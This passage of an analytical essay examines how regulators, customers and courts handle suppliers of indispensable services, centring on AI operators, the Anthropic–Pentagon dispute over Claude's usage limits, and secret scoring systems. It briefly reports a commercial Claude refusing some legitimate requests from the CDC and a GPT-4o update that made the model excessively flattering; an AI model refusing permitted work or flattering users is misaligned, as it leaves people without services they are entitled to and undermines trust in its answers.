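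Regulators have other sanctions that spare existing users. They can bar a company from taking new customers, place a monitor inside it, or seek the removal of its managers. Prosecutors can charge individual executives. In 2004 a judge at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission barred the auditor Ernst & Young from accepting new publicly traded audit clients for six months, while its existing clients kept their auditor. The firm had done business with a company it audited.

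### What happened with large auditors and banks

Finance offers a better test of these ideas than AI, because prosecutors there have had to decide whether to bring down firms that many others relied on. In March 2002 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees, for obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Andersen's staff had shredded documents. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing of the firm remained.

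Andersen's roughly 2,300 publicly traded American clients found other auditors, so the firm was not indispensable to them by the earlier test. Its employees and partners bore most of the damage. But its collapse reduced the five largest audit firms to four. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2003 that those four audited companies that made 99% of all sales by publicly traded American companies. If another had closed, some large companies would have struggled to find an auditor that was both big enough and free of conflicts of interest. Using the same sanction against one of the remaining four would therefore have done more harm.

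Their caution showed in 2005, when KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade taxes through fraudulent shelters. The Justice Department agreed to a deferred prosecution instead of seeking to convict the firm. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file charges and drop them later if the company keeps to agreed terms. KPMG paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and gave up parts of its tax business. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. Prosecutors did charge individual KPMG partners and employees.

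Regulators elsewhere have been bolder. In 2006 Japan's Financial Services Agency suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's four largest auditors, from most statutory audits for two months. The agency chose July and August, when clients could most easily manage without an auditor because many Japanese companies had just completed their annual accounts. The firm lost many clients and, after another scandal, closed in 2007.

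The HSBC settlement of December 2012 is the clearest case in which officials openly cited disruption as a reason not to prosecute. The bank admitted that weak controls had allowed Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers to launder at least $881 million through its American arm, and that it had processed payments for countries under US sanctions. It paid about $1.9 billion, received a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and accepted a monitor. No HSBC executive faced criminal charges over these failures. Lanny Breuer, who led the Justice Department's criminal division, said that charges would almost certainly have cost the bank its American licence and destabilised the banking system. A report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee later found that the department's leaders had overruled their own money-laundering section, which had recommended prosecution. Britain's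 finance minister, George Osborne, had also warned American officials about the risk to financial stability.

This fits the credibility condition, but officials may have overestimated the disruption. In 2014 BNP Paribas, a bank of comparable size, pleaded guilty to violating American sanctions and paid almost $9 billion. Regulators had agreed beforehand not to revoke its licence. They suspended some of its dollar payments for a year and delayed the start so that the bank and its customers could prepare. No banking crisis followed. Much of the feared damage in the HSBC case would have come from what other regulators did after a conviction, and the BNP case suggests that officials could have limited it by coordinating with them.

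Andersen may also be a poor guide to how convictions affect companies. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), examined publicly traded companies that American courts convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of the conviction. Audit firms are unusually fragile, since they sell little besides their reputation and can't audit public companies after a felony conviction. An AI operator is more like BNP, because it owns software, contracts and often data centres that would still be useful after a guilty plea.

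A customer or regulator that can't credibly threaten to end a service may still be able to insist on seeing how it works. HSBC escaped a conviction, but for five years a monitor inside the bank examined its controls and reported on them to the authorities. Few AI companies have faced anything as intrusive.

### OpenAI's "backstop" and the question of bailouts

The public argument about dependence in AI has so far been mostly about money. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* event that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its data centres. She spoke of a "backstop", a guarantee under which the government would cover loans the company could not repay. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop*, the interviewer asked whether she meant a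 federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered "Exactly". Friar said such a guarantee would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same assets.

She withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that the word had "muddied the point", and that she had meant only that government and industry should both help to build industrial capacity (ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*). The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres (Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). He added that if OpenAI made mistakes it couldn't fix, "we should fail" (PC Gamer's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is not looking for government rescue* quotes more of his post). On a podcast shortly before, he had described the federal government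 as a kind of insurer of last resort for anything that becomes big enough.

OpenAI had asked for public support nine days before Friar spoke. In a letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees, but these were for manufacturers of products such as transformers, cables and processed metals. This does not contradict Altman's denial, which concerned guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, although OpenAI would benefit from cheaper equipment.

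In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that the requests might be part of a deliberate effort by OpenAI to entangle itself with the government and the wider economy, so that the government would have no choice but to rescue it. She pointed to its debts and to a loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025. She also said that OpenAI had sought loan guarantees that could prop up its own data centres, which goes further than Lehane's wording. The requests and debts are weak evidence of such a plan, since most companies that build expensive infrastructure would like cheaper loans.

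David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. Reed Albergotti similarly argues in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (2025) that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and that technology companies are not comparable with banks. They are partly right, because depositors can empty a bank within days, whereas a bankrupt AI company would leave behind models and machines that a buyer could run. But the hospital network would need somebody to keep paying for the AI company's staff and electricity until the sale, and having five competing developers is little help to a customer that needs nine months to switch.

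Sacks's argument is also weaker if several companies get into trouble together. In August 2026 Jeffrey Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another industry too big to fail, according to CNA's *Fed's Schmid says finances around AI buildout merit watching*. The phrase comes from banking and describes a firm whose collapse would do so much damage that the government feels forced to rescue it. On 25 September he asked whether the US was moving towards a "too-big-to-fail AI ecosystem" (CNA's *Fed's Schmid*). He meant a network of firms and contracts, and he wanted the Federal Reserve to find out what it contained. As Reporter.gr notes, he did not say that the sector was already too big to fail.

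The network he described has grown quickly. The Next Web's *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big’* puts large technology companies' AI spending commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion and reports that chip makers, cloud companies and model developers invest in one another. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that disappointing returns could cause a long fall in investment that spreads through the financial system (Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026)). Neither warning is about whether regulators can inspect these companies or give them orders.

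### Why a rescue is not immunity

A government can tighten its control over a company while rescuing it. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and the US government took a stake of almost 80% and had the chief executive replaced. In 2012, by contrast, HSBC was profitable and needed no rescue, but officials decided that prosecuting it was too dangerous. A financially healthy AI operator could likewise be hard to sanction, while one close to bankruptcy could have to accept whatever terms the government set.

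But public guarantees can connect the two problems. In the example of the hospital network with a working fallback, suspending the supplier would prevent 50 units of harm and cause 30 of disruption. Suppose the government has also guaranteed 100 units of the supplier's debt, and suspension would raise by 40 percentage points the chance of a default in which lenders recover nothing. The government can then expect to lose another 40 units. The total expected harm from suspension is now 70 units, more than the 50 it would prevent, so the threat to suspend fails again even though the fallback works. A tax credit creates less of this conflict, because the government doesn't get the money back by sparing the company.

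There seems to be no public case yet of a regulator dropping an order against an AI company because too many people relied on its service. The Pentagon's removal of Claude and the government order on Anthropic's Fable 5 model suggest that officials will sometimes accept the disruption. But a regulator that never issues an order because it fears the consequences would leave much less of a public record than one that drops an order.

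## How an operator can withhold, restrict or change a service others need

An operator has four main powers over a service that its customers can't quickly replace. It can cut off access, forbid some uses by contract, change the model through updates, or train it to refuse some tasks. The supplier of the hospital network's triage model, for example, could close the network's account, ban the model's use for children, install a version that ranks chest pain differently, or train the model not to rank pregnant patients at all.

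### What each power requires

The extent of these powers depends mostly on whose computers run the model. When the operator hosts it, every customer request goes to computers the operator controls, so the operator can close an account within minutes, switch to a new version overnight, or add a filter that blocks certain requests. When a customer installs its own copy, the operator may have no connection to that copy. Armed forces and intelligence agencies sometimes run their copies on networks isolated from the internet.

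| Power | What the operator needs | What remains on an isolated government network |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off access | Control of the servers, the account or a licence check | It can refuse support and newer models, but the installed copy keeps running |
| Forbid uses by contract | No technical access, but some way to learn of breaches | It can sue or end the contract if it finds out |
| Change the model | Control of the hosted model, or a customer willing to install the update | It can offer a new version, which the customer may test and reject |
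| Train the model to refuse | Control of training before delivery | The trained refusals stay in the model |

An isolated copy protects an agency well against a sudden cut-off, as long as the software contains no licence that expires. But the operator regains some leverage over time, because the agency needs its cooperation to get the next model.

If a customer breaks a contractual ban, the operator can enforce it only if it finds out. An operator that hosts the model can check records of how customers use it. If the model runs on an isolated network, the operator would probably learn of a breach only from the customer's staff or the press.

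An operator can change a hosted service for everyone at once by updating it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Users had not chosen the update and could not reverse it themselves.

Training is the only one of the four powers that still restricts what a model will do once it runs on an isolated network the operator can never access again. A customer can test the model for refusals before using it, but no test covers every request that might come up in an emergency. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the incident in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in a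 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and she found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

### Starlink coverage in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service, not an AI system, but it is the best-known case of a private operator deciding where a service works during a war. SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, operates Starlink and can switch coverage on or off by area. Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink for communications after Russia invaded in February 2022.

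In his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near Crimea in 2022 as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. According to the book, the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson then corrected his account.

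In July 2025 Reuters reported a different incident, citing three people familiar with it. They said that in late September 2022 Musk ordered coverage cut in areas including parts of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing, and that at least a hundred terminals lost service. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

If Reuters is right, Musk withdrew a service that soldiers were using in battle, which is more serious than declining to extend it to a new area. But even by Musk's own account of the Crimean incident, the head of a company helped determine whether a military operation could succeed. Ukraine kept using Starlink because it had no comparable replacement.

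### Microsoft and three of its customers

Microsoft faced three disputes in 2025 over services it could stop remotely. One involved Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom President Trump sanctioned in February. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped serving the court. It acknowledged that Khan had lost access to its services, but did not make clear whether the company or the court had disconnected him. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

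The facts are clearer for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union put Nayara under sanctions on 18 July 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended its email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. The suspension was disruptive, but the refinery kept running and Nayara turned to an Indian email provider, so Microsoft was not indispensable by the earlier test.

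In August *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. After a review, the company disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services in September. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's data. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article.

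Microsoft found evidence supporting that report only after journalists had published it, even though the data was on Microsoft's own servers. In May, the company had said it couldn't see how customers used its software on the customers' own servers. A ban on certain uses is therefore weak if the operator can't detect violations, even if it firmly intends to enforce the ban.

The other two disputes arose from sanctions, so they are also evidence of what a state can do through an operator. A government with power over Microsoft can affect a court in The Hague or a refinery in Gujarat without controlling either. The export-control order on Anthropic's Fable 5 is a similar case involving an AI model.

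### OpenAI and Cursor

Customers can also lose access to a model because of who owns the application they use it through. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. SpaceX's AI business develops Grok, which competes with OpenAI's models.

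Cursor also offers models from other developers, so its users stood to lose only one option. They also had about eleven weeks to prepare. Windsurf, a similar coding program, got less than five days' notice before Anthropic cut off most of its direct access to Claude in June 2025, according to Windsurf's chief executive. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time.

Refusing to supply a competitor is ordinary business, and losing the service endangered no one in either case. The same decision could do far more harm in a hospital. If a rival of the model's developer bought the triage company, the developer could stop supplying the model. The hospitals would then lose the service, even though they had broken no rule and had no contract with the developer.

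### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, involved all four powers. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* calls Anthropic the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

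The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. According to Judge Lin, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human deciding to. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

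Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It objected to mass surveillance partly because AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

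Michael described the negotiations differently. He said that at a 4 December meeting Anthropic's leaders told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. He called this an approval role in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, his objection was serious, because even though an exception would have loosened the limit, an officer who needed one during an attack would have had to wait for the company's answer.

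The two sides also disagreed about an overseas operation in which Claude was used. An Anthropic executive had questioned that use when talking to a Pentagon software supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article on a partisan news site, reports that Anthropic's court filings included press reports identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The evidence before Lin did not show what the executive was worried about. Anthropic took no step to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection before the Pentagon acted against the company.

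### The designations of March 2026

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would have excluded the company as a danger and the second would have compelled its services as essential.

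Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, though Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

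The formal designations followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them the next day. Hegseth used two statutes:

- **Section 3252 of title 10** concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.
- **Section 4713 of title 41**, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

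Because there were two statutes, Anthropic had to file two cases, which it did on 9 March, one in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). On 26 March Judge Lin suspended the measures challenged in the California case, including the government-wide ban. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war. Under the two rulings, defence contractors couldn't use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. In June, MLex reported, the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's request to reconsider.

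### Whether Anthropic could reach a deployed model

In a four-page memorandum that contained the government's whole rationale, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If he were right, the Pentagon would have been in much the same position as a customer of a hosted service.

The evidence before Judge Lin contradicted him. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it has no further part in the deployment. The model doesn't change after that, and Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program records risk scores for the prompts, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before approving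 it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

Much of this evidence came from Anthropic's head of public sector business, who had an interest in the outcome. But the government had access to the same systems and offered nothing to rebut him. It had also begun auditing its Anthropic software for signs of intrusion and did not claim to have found any. By the time of the August ruling, it had backed away from its claim of a back door and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings people can't fully inspect.

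The risk from training was harder for Anthropic to dismiss. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the D.C. Circuit still saw a risk because Anthropic had trained the model and might be able to send out updates later. Lin had found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon. The two findings are compatible if they refer to different times, since a developer that can't enforce its contract on an installed copy can still train the next model to refuse the same uses. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a broad refusal to help with surveillance, but they could miss one that appears only in rare circumstances.

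### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The General Services Administration suspended it on its shared AI platform on 27 February, and the government's personnel office blocked it with immediate effect. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Lin's order also cites a 2 March message from the Department of Health and Human Services telling its employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that the department had not already planned for the loss of a supplier.

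On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks within 180 days, or by about 1 September. The prohibition also covered defence contractors, who had to find out where they used Claude and whether their subcontractors' products contained it. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts, had work disrupted and might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Some didn't know how to treat work that Claude had already helped to produce.

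At least one partner of Anthropic, with a multimillion-dollar annual contract, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. But a contract alone doesn't mean that a model is in use on classified networks, and there is no public evidence of how well the substitutes performed there or what the change cost the Pentagon.

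### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as sabotage and hacking, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The statute also required Hegseth to explain why less intrusive measures wouldn't work, and he had not done so. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead, and Anthropic had offered to help it do that.

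Lin also found that the government had violated the Constitution by punishing Anthropic without first giving it notice and a chance to respond, and by retaliating against its public criticism. Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk rose when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin doubted that an official would write this to a company he believed might sabotage military systems.

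Her ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government conceded that Hegseth's order had no basis in the statute. If the order had stood, a company that sold boots to the army could have lost its military business for using Claude in its accounts department.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

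The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company "manipulates" a model under the statute when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought its motives irrelevant because section 4713, unlike section 3252, covers any person, not only an adversary.

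Katsas accepted the Pentagon's worry that Claude might fail during an operation. He reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

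Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the statute to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She wrote that under the majority's interpretation, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

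Her concern is well founded, because developers train every leading commercial model to refuse some requests, so on the majority's interpretation they all manipulate their products. The Secretary must still find a significant risk and conclude that milder measures aren't reasonably available. But these limits protect a supplier only if judges examine the Secretary's reasons closely. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority treated gaps in the procedure as harmless because a fuller process would not have changed Hegseth's mind.

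The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently. Their findings about the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every business that serves the military. On that evidence, Lin's finding of retaliation is more convincing, although the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure.

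On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. By 20 November the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the section 4713 designation remains in force, but the section 3252 designation does not.

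### A private veto or a refusal to sell

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The argument for his view is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and that Congress and the courts decide which military uses are lawful. On this view, a supplier that adds its own limits is making policy without having been elected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also argues that a military can't plan properly when a "mission-critical AI vendor reserves control over lawful military uses".

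Anthropic's defenders see it as a supplier that declined to sell its product for two purposes. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and Anthropic did not try to stop the Pentagon from buying another model for those uses. On this view, a company that won't help build an autonomous weapon has no more of a veto than an engineer who turns down a job. Forcing the company to agree would give the government a power over private judgement that it doesn't need as long as it can buy elsewhere.

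Whether such limits amount to a veto therefore depends largely on whether the customer can leave and whether it knows the limits in advance. Both conditions largely held here. The two limits had been in the usage policy from the start, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. The charge of a veto would be much stronger if Anthropic had hidden a refusal in the model, or if every capable developer had imposed the same limits, because the Pentagon would then have had to accept a private company's rule or do without the technology.

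### How indispensable Claude was

Most civilian agencies could do without Claude, judging by how quickly they removed it, though nobody has published an account of the work they lost. It is less clear whether the Pentagon could. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk but ordered it to keep serving the department for up to six months, which suggests he expected an immediate stop to do harm. But the phase-out may have been merely convenient, and the department was willing to begin it during a military conflict.

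Claude Gov also didn't meet the third part of the test for indispensability, which is that the operator can freely decide whether the service continues. Anthropic couldn't shut down the installed copies, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon may have needed Claude badly, but Anthropic had little power to exploit that need in the short term.

The government had considerable power over Anthropic. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. A smaller company might have given in, whatever its views on autonomous weapons.

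Anthropic had more leverage over access to its next model, Mythos. The Pentagon could keep running its installed copies of Claude without Anthropic's help, but it needed Anthropic to provide Mythos. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and offered it first for defensive cybersecurity work. Within weeks, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on it. According to press reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it.

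## How operators keep decisions from being examined

The supplier of the hospital network's triage model refused an audit by citing trade secrets. It could instead have said that nobody knows why the model ranks older patients with chest pain too low, and this might be true. Most current AI uses large neural networks, which calculate answers from billions of numbers that developers set by training rather than by hand. Developers often can't trace one patient's ranking to a reason a doctor would recognise.

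But the supplier probably does know how the model performed in tests on patients over 70, which version was running on a given night, and whether other hospitals have complained. If it withholds these facts, the obstacle is secrecy, not the difficulty of the technology.

A court can order a supplier to hand over a test report, but it can't obtain an explanation of a model's decisions if nobody has one. An investigator has to look for that explanation by experimenting, for example by giving the model pairs of patient records that differ only in age and comparing how it ranks them. These experiments require access to the model, which the supplier also controls. A supplier therefore can't justify withholding records or access by saying that nobody understands neural networks.

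### Contracts, departing staff and classified files

A contract can forbid customers from discussing faults. Some American suppliers of electronic health records used to bar hospitals from sharing screenshots or describing problems with the software, so a hospital that found a dangerous fault could not freely warn others. In 2016 Congress banned such terms for suppliers that want federal certification, but an AI supplier that doesn't need the certification can still ask customers to accept them. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* points out that even a customer with a right to an audit may have to negotiate over which data the auditor sees and whether anyone may publish the results.

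Companies can also silence their own staff. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity had made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised, saying that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms.

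There is no public evidence that these agreements hid a particular danger. But they bound the people most likely to know of one, and outsiders couldn't tell how many had kept quiet, because the agreements were secret. Whistleblower laws override such agreements only for certain kinds of reports.

Governments have a stronger tool, security classification. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret electronic equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. Citing national security, the Air Force refused to hand over the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. In 2000 the daughter of one of the dead men found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and gave no details of the secret equipment. A federal appeals court later held that the Air Force could still have had honest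 reasons in the 1950s to protect information about the bomber. An agency that runs an AI model on a classified network likewise decides what outsiders learn about its mistakes.

### Two secret scores in American courts

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Unlike a patent, it doesn't have to be registered, so a company can call almost anything a trade secret and leave others to dispute it. Two American courts have ruled on whether public bodies may rely on scores whose formula is a trade secret.

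| | *State v. Loomis* (2016) | *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | COMPAS, from the company Northpointe: how likely a defendant is to reoffend | EVAAS, from the company SAS: how much a teacher improved pupils' test results |
| At stake | A prison sentence | A job |
| Role of the score | One item in a report to the sentencing judge | A stated ground for ending a teacher's contract |
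| What the person could check | His answers and criminal record, but not the formula | Not the calculation, even with an expert's help |
| Result | Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence | A federal court let the teachers' claim go to trial, and the school district settled |

Eric Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison after a COMPAS report rated him a high risk. He argued that he couldn't challenge a score whose method was secret. The Wisconsin court said he could check the information that went into it, and that the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But it required future reports to include warnings for judges about the score's limits, including the secrecy of the method, and said a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

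Letting people check the inputs is a weak answer, because a nurse can confirm that a patient's age and blood pressure are correct without learning whether the triage model weighs them sensibly. Judge Stephen Smith, who heard the Houston case, asked the better question of whether a teacher could verify the score itself. SAS had refused to show its method even to the school district. The teachers' expert got limited access under a court order that kept the method secret, but still could not reproduce the scores.

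Smith wrote that if a public body bases such decisions on secret algorithms that deny people a fair process, the remedy is to end the policy and keep the trade secret protected. SAS therefore kept its algorithm secret, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

The results differed mostly because the Wisconsin court could treat the score as one piece of evidence among several, while in Houston the score alone could be the reason for ending a contract. The stakes do not explain the difference, since prison is worse than dismissal. The Houston ruling also came before a trial, so it was not a final judgment for the teachers. After both cases, the obvious response for an agency that wants to keep using a secret score is to call it advisory, even if officials nearly always follow it.

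Neither case was mainly about technology that nobody can explain. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office, a government-owned company, mounted the longest known defence of a faulty computer system that its users couldn't do without. In 2000 it introduced an accounting system called Horizon across its branches, most of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When the real amount fell short, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster. The Japanese company Fujitsu operated Horizon, with the Post Office as its customer.

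According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, about 1,000 people were prosecuted, only 50 to 60 escaped conviction, and some 236 went to prison. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and its main evidence was often Horizon's data.

*Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), by the High Court judge who tried a claim by more than 500 subpostmasters, gives the most detailed account of who could see which data. Subpostmasters could see branch reports and a log of their transactions, which they could print on till rolls, but only for 42 days, later 60. The Post Office had summaries of the branch data. Only Fujitsu held the full audit record, which included every key pressed in a branch. The Post Office had to request extracts, and Fujitsu charged hundreds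 of pounds for each one above a yearly allowance.

In October 2012, a customer's telephone bill payment of £76.09 at the post office in the village of Lepton was reversed in the accounts, and the Post Office's summary data listed the reversal as the subpostmaster's. He denied it, paid the money and hired a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer eventually checked the audit record and found that the subpostmaster had not reversed the payment. Few people would hire an accountant over £76, and Fraser noted that without one the Post Office would have kept the money.

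A change in English criminal law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the rule, and courts went back to presuming that a machine works unless there is evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster on trial therefore had to point to a fault in Horizon, while the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's internal records. In one of those records, from February 2006, a Fujitsu specialist wrote that a problem had "been around for years" and affected several branches most weeks.

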